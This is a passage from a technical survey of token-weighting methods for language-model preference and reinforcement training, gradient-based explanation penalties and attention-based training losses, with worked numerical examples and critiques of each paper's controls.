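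$$I_t = \big\|\nabla_{e_t} \max_v z_v\big\|_1$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit for vocabulary item $v$ at the last step. This target is an odd choice for preference training because the final token is often a full stop or an end marker, and the words that best predict it may not be the ones that made a person prefer the response.

Single gradients are noisy, so TI-DPO mixes them with a fixed bell curve over positions:

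$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_u I_u} + (1-\lambda)\,G_t$$

The curve $G_t$ peaks in the middle of the response and has a standard deviation of a quarter of the response's length. The paper's second reason for the curve is that language models tend to neglect the middle of a text. The curve contributes about seven times as much to the middle token's weight as to the first or last token's, even if the last few words contain the answer. The main runs used $\lambda = 0.7$.

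TI-DPO uses these weights in the weighted DPO loss and adds a triplet loss, which pulls a third response, generated by the model, towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. Together, the changes roughly double the training time.

Over three models and six benchmarks, the average rose from 57.7 with DPO to 62.3 with TI-DPO. The paper also removed parts of the method, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Averaged over its six skill categories, the results were:

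| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Equal weights | 56.6 |
| No triplet loss | 58.3 |
| No bell curve | 58.5 |
| Full method | 60.7 |

By this test, the weights add 4.1 points over equal weighting. Another experiment in the paper makes the gradient look less important, because using it alone was barely better than using only the bell curve, which ignores what the words are. With the gradient alone, the model scored 80.2 on school maths problems and 81.0 on following instructions, compared with 79.8 and 80.8 with the curve alone. The usual mixture of the two beat both, scoring 81.0 and 81.9.

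The paper illustrates its weights with a question about a headache. "Promptly" gets the top weight in a response advising medical attention, and "casually" gets the top weight in one suggesting painkillers. These weights are plausible, but the example doesn't show that the preference depended on the highest-weighted tokens. The paper's theorems don't show this either, because they assume that unimportant tokens already have low weights.

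### Gradients on parameters

TI-DPO's gradient measures how the output changes with the input. Training uses a different gradient, which measures how a token's probability changes with the network's parameters.

An input gradient is a saliency signal in the usual sense, while a parameter gradient shows what the model would learn from a token. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ and one input $x$ assigns the correct label a probability of $\sigma(\theta x)$. With $\theta = 2$ and $x = 0.1$, the log-probability has a derivative of 0.90 with respect to the input and 0.045 with respect to the parameter. The prediction is sensitive to the input, but training on this example would hardly change the parameter.

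Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, started from the size of the parameter gradient. In preference training, they found that a few tokens had much larger gradients than the rest. Computing a separate gradient for every token would take too long, so they used the token's probability instead. The identity

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y_t)\|}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

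suggests why this works, since a small probability in the denominator makes the gradient large. In their measurements, the two were strongly and negatively correlated throughout training.

ConfPO's loss uses only the tokens whose probability is at or below the response's average. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.6, the average is 0.66 and the loss uses the second and fourth. ConfPO updates this selection as the model trains, without extra compute. The share of tokens selected rose from about 40% to between 45% and 49%.

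The baseline was SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, ConfPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.0% to 28.3% and the unadjusted rate from 25.7% to 32.7%. Selecting the same share of tokens at random gave 24.0% and 22.8%. Training on the high-probability tokens alone did not improve the results. On a Llama-3 model already trained to follow instructions, ConfPO raised the adjusted rate by only 0.3 points.

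These results show that improbable tokens are useful for preference training, but not that the preferences depended on those tokens, because a rare synonym can also have a low probability.

### Gradients that can point the wrong way

Two responses to the same question usually share correct content, and DPO lowers the probability of that content in the rejected response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of the parameter gradient to limit this damage. For each rejected token, it computes the gradient $g_t^-$ that would make the token more likely and takes its dot product with a gradient $g^+$ that would make the preferred response more likely. A positive dot product means that penalising the token would also make the preferred response less likely.

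They repeat the comparison with the average gradient over all the preferred responses in the dataset, and let $s_t$ be the larger of the two dot products. The weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right)$$

If three rejected tokens have dot products of 4, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula keeps rejected tokens' weights between 0.27 and 0.73, rather than using the full range from 0 to 1. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1.

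The weights can distinguish two uses of the same word. In a rejected answer about chemical compounds, "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. Weights based only on word frequency or position could not do this reliably.

The gradients come from a small set of parameters added to a frozen copy of the starting model. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, but the researchers could reuse them in later runs. Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights stay fixed while the trained model's gradients change.

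A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks when trained with GAW-PO and 41.02 with DPO. The comparison is uneven because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly under ordinary settings and differed only when the researchers let the model move much further from its reference copy. In that case, the model trained with DPO lost almost all its ability, while the one trained with GAW-PO reached 47.82.

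Much of that recovery came from weakening the penalty. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, produced a score of 45.73, and random weights between 0 and 1 produced 44.46. Matching weights to tokens therefore added about two points over equal weights. More than half of this gain came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.40 to 75.35.

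Dutulescu and colleagues also retested TI-DPO's weights without the triplet loss. The average was 40.91, slightly below DPO's 41.02. This shows that weights from input gradients don't reliably improve preference training by themselves, but it doesn't refute the earlier gains, because the model, data and benchmarks differed from those in the original paper.

### Giving sensitive tokens less weight

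The methods so far mostly give more weight to tokens with high importance scores or large gradients, but Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR) reduces the weight of tokens it classifies as sensitive. He, Wu and Wang (2026) developed it in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* after testing an idea behind self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given extra information, such as the correct answer.

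They took 400 maths solutions and recomputed the probability of every token after adding a comment to the prompt. One comment called the solution correct and "absolutely wonderful", and the other called it wrong and "absolutely terrible". If the changes in probability carried information about correctness, the two comments should have changed each token's probability in opposite directions. Most tokens' probabilities hardly changed. Among those that changed noticeably under both comments, more than 91% changed in the same direction.

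The tokens that moved most were often "Wait", "Therefore", "But" and full stops. Digits and arithmetic operators tended to move little. He, Wu and Wang concluded that the shifts mainly reflect wording choices the model could easily have made differently, so these tokens should get less credit.

A token's sensitivity $s_t$ is the larger absolute change in its log-probability under the two comments. Its weight before rescaling is

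$$w_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t < 0.05\\ 1 - \gamma\big(1 - e^{-10(s_t-0.05)}\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, no weight falls below 0.8. The program then rescales the weights to average 1, so the remaining tokens gain some credit.

On five sets of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 49.0 with GRPO and 53.7 with CSCR. Qwen3-4B averaged 71.2 with GRPO and 73.3 with CSCR. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which removes much of the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

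### One sequence under both rules

OAR gives more weight to important tokens, meaning those that affect the answer. CSCR gives less weight to sensitive tokens, meaning those affected by a change in the prompt. The two methods are not opposites, because they measure different effects.

The example below uses the line "So 60 × 1.25." from a correct solution with an advantage of 1, and treats each number as one token. Both sets of scores are invented. The last column reverses CSCR's rule, so that sensitive tokens gain weight.

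| Token | Importance | Sensitivity | OAR weight | CSCR weight | Reversed CSCR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| × | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2.17 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| . | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.06 |

For "1.25", OAR's formula gives 1 + 2 × 0.6/0.6 = 3, and dividing by the line's average of 1.38 gives a final weight of 2.17. For "So", CSCR's formula gives 1 − 0.2 × (1 − $e^{-2.5}$) = 0.82, and dividing by the average of 0.94 gives 0.87.

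Both rules move credit from "So" and the full stop to the numbers. OAR moves far more, but the rules agree on most tokens in the line. If real scores follow this pattern, the gains from OAR and CSCR are compatible, and both fit the idea that calculations should get more credit than connecting words.

### Where the results do conflict

The clearest conflict is within CSCR's experiments. He et al. also trained the smaller model with the rule reversed, using the same sensitivity scores and $\gamma$ of 0.2. Reducing the weight of sensitive tokens worked best, but increasing it also beat GRPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from weighting tokens slightly unevenly, whichever ones get more weight.

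Alternatively, each direction might help for a different reason. Extra credit for "Wait" and "But" might encourage the model to try other approaches, while extra credit for digits might improve its calculations. The training curves fit the first effect, because stronger upweighting made the model's choices more varied, though it improved accuracy only a little. Testing random weights with the same spread would help decide between the explanations, but He and colleagues compared only the two directions.

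The strength of the weighting mattered more than its direction in these runs. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 or 1 in the downweighting rule made training collapse, and rewards fell close to zero. A model that stops learning when to use connecting words can no longer write a coherent solution, even if those words may contain little information about the calculation.

CSCR also conflicts with the attention results on punctuation. Boosting only delimiters with high attention flow improved maths scores, whereas CSCR takes credit away from many full stops. Both experiments used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but solutions were about a thousand tokens long in the attention study and around ten thousand in CSCR. Learning where to end a step may help more in a short solution, but no experiment has tested this.

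ConfPO and CSCR probably also treat many connecting words differently. A word such as "Wait" is often one of several reasonable continuations, so its probability is low and ConfPO would tend to select it. But ConfPO was tested on preferences between chat responses, which can depend on wording, while a maths checker marks only the answer.

| Method | Tokens that get more weight | Training task | Result of the main control |
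|---|---|---|---|
| OAR | Those that affect the answer | Maths | Random weights: no gain |
| TI-DPO | Those that affect the final logit, and those near the middle | Preferences | Random weights: worse than equal weights |
| ConfPO | Those with low probability | Preferences | Random selection: worse than using all tokens |
| GAW-PO | Rejected tokens that conflict with the preferred response | Preferences | Equal weights: most of the rescue, but two points lower |
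| CSCR | Those that the added comments hardly affect | Maths | Reversed weights: a smaller gain |

ConfPO has the cleanest control of the five. It either keeps or drops each token, so random selection at the same rate changes only which tokens the loss uses. GAW-PO's random weights range from 0 to 1, more widely than the weights they replace, and this extra unevenness may explain why they did worse than equal weights.

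The evidence that the choice of tokens contributed to the gains is fairly good for OAR, ConfPO and GAW-PO. It is weaker for TI-DPO because of the retest, and for CSCR because the reversed rule succeeded. None of these results establishes a general rule that important tokens should get more weight, because each method defines importance differently. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same task with each score, first giving high-scoring tokens more weight, then giving them less, and then shuffling each response's weights among its tokens.

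## Losses computed on input gradients

The token-weighting methods use gradients to decide how much each token counts. A loss can also include the model's input gradient as a separate term, so that training changes the gradient directly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an evaluation of methods that use explanations to guide training, describes these losses as the classical approach.

### Differentiating twice

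Training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters, so if the loss contains an input gradient, the program has to differentiate a derivative. For example, a two-layer network with output $f(x) = uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are the only parameters, has input gradient $uv$. A penalty on the squared gradient is $(uv)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $2uv^2$. With $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, the gradient is 6, the penalty is 36 and the penalty's derivative is 24, so gradient descent on the penalty decreases $u$. If the program detached the input gradient, the penalty would still add 36 to the loss but would not affect the update.

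For any differentiable model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\;\nabla_\theta \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The last factor is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the parameters. The program never builds the full table of these derivatives. It records the operations of the backward pass that produced the input gradient, then backpropagates through that record. In PyTorch, the option `create_graph=True` keeps the record:

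```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
logp = model(x).log_softmax(-1)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(logp.sum(), x, create_graph=True)
loss = F.nll_loss(logp, y, reduction="sum") + lam * ((mask * g) ** 2).sum()
loss.backward()                        # differentiates g as well as logp
```

Drucker and Le Cun called their 1992 method double backpropagation. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, rewrites it for current classifiers as $H + \lambda\|\nabla_x H\|_2^2$, where $H$ is the ordinary classification loss. This version discourages sensitivity to any input feature.

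Penalising the gradient of each output separately multiplies the computation by the number of outputs, as *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) points out. The code above sums the log-probabilities of all classes before differentiating, so it needs only one input gradient per example.

### Penalising features marked as irrelevant

The code implements the loss of Ross and colleagues, apart from a small penalty on the size of the weights. For example $n$ and feature $d$, a person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the feature should not matter and to 0 otherwise. The loss is

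$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They considered enlarging the gradients on relevant features instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

Their main test used the digit dataset with a grey patch in a corner, where the shortcut had cut test accuracy from 96% to 55%. They marked the patch as irrelevant in every training image and trained the network again. Test accuracy returned to the level of a network trained and tested without patches. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the test measured accuracy on images with randomly shaded patches and did not use gradients.

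A second dataset combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with a penalty on the flower measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

Marking features takes work, so Ross and colleagues also measured how many examples need it. They built small coloured images that a network could classify by either the four corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. Without marks, networks always learned the corner rule. Getting them to learn the top-row rule required marking the corners in about 5% of the training images, or in only 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some marked ones.

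The method can also mark irrelevant features automatically. The program trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another, but a person still has to choose among the resulting networks. One repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy on the digits with patches, although some later networks went back to using the patches.

$\lambda$ is hard to tune because validation data usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on the shortcut can have the best validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but far larger values reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

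### When a small gradient does not mean a small effect

In a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the input gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every point. Penalising the gradient on a feature therefore penalises its weight. Once that weight reaches zero, changing the feature does not affect the output.

A nonlinear model gives no such guarantee, because the penalty only applies at the training examples. As an invented illustration, suppose a shortcut feature $x$ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the model computes

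$$f(x) = \sigma\big(50(x - 0.5)\big)$$

The output of $f$ is almost exactly 0 at $x = 0$ and almost exactly 1 at $x = 1$, so the feature determines it completely. Yet the gradient at both points is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Almost all the change happens around $x = 0.5$, where the gradient reaches 12.5 but there are no training examples. A penalty on the gradient of $f$ at the training examples would therefore be practically zero.

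Whether a real penalty has this blind spot depends partly on which output the program differentiates. For a classifier with two classes, each choice multiplies the gradient of the logit (the raw score before it becomes a probability) by a different factor:

| Output differentiated | Factor when the model is 50% sure | Factor when it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
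| Log-probability of the predicted class | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 0 | 0.98 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 |

Ross and colleagues use the sum, whose gradient keeps nearly its full size when the model is confident. If $f$ were the final probability, their method would penalize the shortcut, because the derivative of the sum has a magnitude of about 50 at both ends. But the flat curve can also occur earlier in the network. If the logit were $10f(x) - 5$, the predicted probability would still move from 0.7% to 99.3%, but the gradient of every output in the table would be close to zero at both ends.

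Experiments on chest X-rays fit the pattern in the table. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 networks to detect seven diseases, using a loss that rewards heat maps that fall inside boxes drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM produces the maps by combining the network's last grid of internal features, weighted by their gradients. Maps computed from gradients of the logits matched the boxes better and were more stable than maps computed from gradients of the probabilities, perhaps because the probability gradients had shrunk for confident predictions.

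*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the blind spot in a network trained on points in a plane, with a penalty on the gradient along the vertical axis. The decision boundary ran vertically at every training point, as intended, but it curved between the points, so the vertical position still affected the prediction. The paper also proves a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions. Even if the slope along the shortcut feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output, and the effect is small only if the whole function is very smooth.

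The penalty has a related weakness in ReLU networks, which Ross and colleagues used in their experiments. These networks are piecewise linear, and the penalty can flatten the piece on which a training example lies, but the penalty's gradient contains no information about where that piece ends.

Input gradients can also shrink when the loss doesn't penalise them. Ross (2018) studied a defence that retrains a network on its own softened predictions. On two datasets of digits and letters, the gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Attacks that relied on those gradients therefore left the images unchanged, which made the network look robust. Images altered using another network's gradients fooled it as usual.

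In the same experiments, by contrast, input changes computed from the gradients of networks trained with double backpropagation fooled all the other networks too, so those gradients still reflected real weaknesses. A gradient penalty can therefore work as intended, but a low penalty at the end of training does not by itself show that it did.

### Smoother models and larger changes

One remedy is to make the model smoother, so that its input gradient at a training example is similar to its gradient at nearby points. In the experiment with points in a plane, a strong penalty on the network's parameters straightened the decision boundary. But a general smoothness penalty also weakens the features that the model should use.

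Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, is another way to smooth it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combined it with a blur applied to the network's internal feature maps. The saliency maps became sparser and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. However, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on a set of larger photographs.

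Another remedy is to replace the gradient at one point with an attribution that covers a larger change. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiply it by the difference between the two inputs. Bhusal and colleagues compare the two formulas for a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. The plain gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, which vanishes wherever $H$ is flat. Integrated gradients divide the total change in $H$ between the baseline and the input among the input features. In the invented example, with a baseline of 0, they assign the shortcut a score of 1 at $x = 1$, but still assign it 0 at $x = 0$ because the input equals the baseline. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses a loss of this kind to train a text classifier, matching its integrated gradients to a target score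 for each word.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which helps only if the noise is wide enough. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average gradient below 0.0001 at both ends, while a standard deviation of 0.5 gives about 0.48.

The most direct approach is to change the marked features and penalise the effect. Heo and colleagues do this by training the model to classify correctly after the worst change they can find to those features. They tested this on a harder version of the digit task, in which a misleading pattern filled half of every image, and on photographs of plant leaves and skin lesions with known shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst.

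| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise in marked features | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes to marked features | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty helped on all three tasks despite its blind spot. Worst-case changes helped more, and random noise was the weakest remedy. The combination did much better on the digits, where half the pixels were misleading, probably because the worst change is hard to find when there are many irrelevant features.

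Heo and colleagues also compared gradients on the digit task. In the model trained with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the misleading half was 0.0023, about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. Another model, trained with guaranteed bounds on the effect of changing the marked pixels, had a gradient of 6.7 on the misleading half, a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had made the first model less sensitive to the digit as well as to the misleading half. By the penalised quantity alone, that model looked thousands of times better than the other, but the two had almost the same worst-group accuracy.

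### Penalising a concept inside the network

A person can mark a patch of pixels, but many shortcuts have no fixed location in the input. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the same idea to a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations. If $z$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $s(z)$ is the output computed from it, the gradient version of their penalty is the average of

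$$\langle \nabla_z s(z),\, v\rangle^2$$

They also test versions based on integrated gradients, on SmoothGrad, and on swapping the concept's value with another example's. They prove that when $s$ is linear, each of these penalties is zero exactly when the output gives the concept no weight.

Their test used photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The researchers found the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Versions of the penalty applied at the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%. At an earlier layer, accuracy ranged from 85.9% for multiplying the gradient by the activation to 93.8% for swapping values.

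A penalty on an internal direction can stop working during training because the network can change which direction represents the background. Pixel penalties don't have this problem, since the network cannot move a grey patch within the image. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the network shifted its representation of the background to a direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

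### Saliency guided training

The methods above need a person to specify what is irrelevant. Saliency guided training, the masking method of Ismail and colleagues, uses the model's own gradients instead. In each batch, it overwrites the $k$ features with the lowest gradients, turning $x$ into $\tilde x$, and the loss penalises the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x))$ between the two predictions. The gradients for the next batch are then computed from the updated model.

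If four features have gradients of 0.9, 0.02, 0.4 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2, the program overwrites the second and fourth features. The update then trains the model to give the same prediction without them. Their gradients will probably be even lower next time, so the program is likely to overwrite them again.

The method doesn't need to differentiate a second time, because it uses the gradients only to choose which features to overwrite. It is still slow because every batch needs extra passes. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training took 124 epochs instead of 118, so total training time was about 3.3 times as long.

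A flat gradient causes a different error here. In the invented example, the feature that determines the output has almost no gradient, so the program would rank it last and overwrite it. Overwriting it would change the prediction, and the loss would then train the model to stop using the feature. That helps if the feature is a shortcut, but it is harmful if the model should be using the feature.

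An ordinary shortcut is more likely to survive. If a network already relies on a grey patch, the patch has a high gradient, so the program leaves it unchanged and overwrites other pixels. The loss then rewards the network for not relying on those other pixels. Ismail and colleagues tested images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and birds, but none contained a planted shortcut, so the experiments don't show how often this happens.

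### Are the reported gains independent of the training?

Ismail and colleagues report that saliency guided training makes gradient maps more faithful without reducing accuracy. On images of digits, they deleted the pixels with the highest saliency and measured how quickly accuracy fell. For every saliency method they tried, accuracy fell faster in models trained with saliency guided training.

For text, they used two scores from a benchmark called ERASER. If $R$ is the set of words that the map ranks highest and $f_j$ is the probability of the predicted class,

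$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_j(x) - f_j(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_j(x) - f_j(R)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words should be enough by themselves. With plain gradient maps, the results were:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → guided | Sufficiency, ordinary → guided | Sufficiency of random words |
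|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Checking factual claims | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 | 0.366 |

Results improved clearly on the film reviews but changed little on the other two datasets, where randomly chosen words still had better sufficiency than the words with the highest gradients.

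Sufficiency is hardly an independent test, because it compares the model's predictions on the full text and on the high-gradient words, and the training loss already penalises the difference between them. The two measures only really differ in that training fills the gaps with repeated words. A better score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that the map identifies what the model relies on.

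Comprehensiveness and the pixel-deletion test are less directly related to the loss, but training still affects them. A model that has learned to ignore most of its input should fail sooner when it loses the features it still uses. Its scores on both could therefore improve without the map becoming more accurate, because the model depends on fewer features.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that both ERASER scores can be raised dramatically without changing a model's predictions or explanations on normal text. Their method exploits the difference between normal text and the shortened texts used to compute the scores. Saliency guided training includes altered texts in every batch, so it could unintentionally raise the scores in a similar way.

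The most independent evidence comes from artificial time series in which Ismail and colleagues planted the informative features. They measured the precision of each map, the share of highlighted features that were truly informative, averaged over different cut-offs. The results were mixed across ten datasets, four kinds of network and six saliency methods. Precision rose for all six methods in a convolutional network and in a modified recurrent network. It rose for three and fell for three in a standard recurrent network, and fell for five of the six in a Transformer. With integrated gradients, for example, the Transformer's margin over random highlighting fell from 0.061 to 0.044.

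Saliency guided training did better in a further test. The maps of ordinary recurrent networks tend to highlight the end of a series, wherever the informative part is. After saliency guided training, the maps highlighted planted features equally well at the beginning, middle and end. The method can therefore improve maps by a standard that doesn't depend on its loss. But the benefit varies with the architecture, and the Transformer results give little reason to expect it in language models.

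### Hiding features at random

Saliency guided training is still in use. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025), for instance, applies it to medical images on small devices. It also has a close relative in X-SHIELD, which Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, tested on seven image datasets. X-SHIELD divides an image into 64 squares, fills those with the lowest gradients with the image's average colour, and adds

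$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\tilde x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

to the loss. Using both directions treats the original and altered images equally.

X-SHIELD had higher accuracy than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.9 percentage points. Part of the gain may be luck, because on all but the largest dataset X-SHIELD's result comes from the best of several settings for the share of squares hidden, while ordinary training had no such setting.

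Luengo and Herrera also ran a control that hides squares at random. Across the six smaller datasets, X-SHIELD was only about 0.1 points more accurate than this control on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using gradients to choose which parts of the image to hide therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy gained by hiding parts at random.

The gradients seemed to matter more for the explanations. To avoid evaluating a gradient-based method with gradients, Luengo and Herrera used LIME, which hides parts of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. Compared with random hiding, training with X-SHIELD led to LIME explanations that agreed better from one run to the next and concentrated on fewer squares. The explanations from random hiding better predicted which changes would alter the classification. But LIME hid the same 64 squares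 that X-SHIELD had used in training, so the models had already been trained on images much like those in the test. A more independent check would have computed the explanations with a different kind of alteration, or planted a feature whose importance the researchers knew in advance.

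## Rewarding or penalising attention itself

A loss can include attention directly, as a gradient penalty includes the input gradient. Some methods differentiate the loss through the attention weights instead of detaching them, and others score the attention and add that score to the reward.

### Attention as a policy

In February 2026, Li and colleagues (not the team that studied the yogurt problem) published *Reinforced Attention Learning* (RAL), a method for models that answer questions about images and videos. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the tokens of a good response more likely, but a model can fail a visual question because it misses the relevant part of the image. RAL therefore treats attention as a second policy. A policy is a probability distribution over actions, and here the action is choosing an earlier position to read from.

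For each generated token $t$, the program averages the last layer's attention weights over all heads and rescales the weights on earlier positions to sum to one. The resulting distribution, $p_\theta^t$, covers the question, the image and the response so far. The program compares it with $p_{\mathrm{old}}^t$, the distribution at the time the model wrote the response, and adds this term to the GRPO loss:

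$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[A\;D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_\theta^t \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{old}}^t)\big]$$

$A$ is the response's advantage. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

If the advantage is positive, the loss falls as the divergence shrinks, so training pulls attention back towards the pattern that produced the good response. A negative advantage reverses this, so training pushes attention away from the old pattern, and the upper limit on the divergence keeps this push bounded.

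The paper's derivation shows when the term has any effect. For each earlier position $i$,

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\partial p_\theta^t(i)} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\,p_\theta^t(i)}{p_\theta^t(i)+p_{\mathrm{old}}^t(i)}$$

Before the first update on a batch of responses, the two distributions are the same, so the logarithm is $\ln 1 = 0$ at every position. The attention term contributes nothing until the rest of the loss has changed the model. If the program made only one update per batch, the term would stay at zero throughout training, apart from rounding differences.

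Suppose a token's attention was split 50–50 between two positions, and the first update moved it to 60–40. With an advantage of 1, the term's gradient with respect to the two attention logits is then about +0.025 and −0.025, so gradient descent moves attention back towards 50–50. An advantage of −1 reverses the signs and moves attention further from 50–50. The term has no effect until something else has changed the attention.

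### What RAL gained

Li and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on 165,000 questions with written reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on 51,200 questions with eight responses each. A simple program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The main baseline was GRPO on the same data.

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large images) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
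| ChartQA (charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| NExT-QA (causes and order of events) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| VideoMMMU (expert knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

RAL beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, its lead grew from 1.6 points to 6.3 as the researchers raised the image resolution. RAL also beat Video-R1 on all 15 benchmarks. Video-R1 has the same starting point as RAL and was trained with a bonus for using the order of video frames.

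The GRPO model scored below the original on six of the eight image benchmarks, so part of RAL's lead over GRPO comes from avoiding these drops. RAL could avoid them by pulling attention back towards its earlier pattern, which limits how far training moves the model. A control that applied this pull regardless of the advantage would test that explanation. The drops might also have occurred in the first training stage, for which Li and colleagues give no separate scores.

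They also trained a version of RAL that answers without written reasoning, to isolate the effect of attention. It beat ordinary GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. But they did not train GRPO without written reasoning, so the gain could come from dropping the reasoning. They attribute RAL's results to better visual grounding, but report only benchmark scores, not measurements of where the trained model attends.

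### A second team's test

In *Perception or Reasoning?* (October 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested RAL's loss term as part of a study of why reinforcement learning improves some visual tasks more than others. They gave a model image descriptions written by two stronger models and measured the share of its wrong answers that it then corrected, which they call perceptual headroom. Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks with larger perceptual headroom.

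Their explanation is that a reward or token weight reaches attention only through its effect on the output, whereas a loss on attention adds a gradient of its own. They trained two Qwen3-VL models on about 47,000 image questions, with these results:

| Training | Average, 2B model | Average, 4B model | PerceptionBench, 2B | PerceptionBench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
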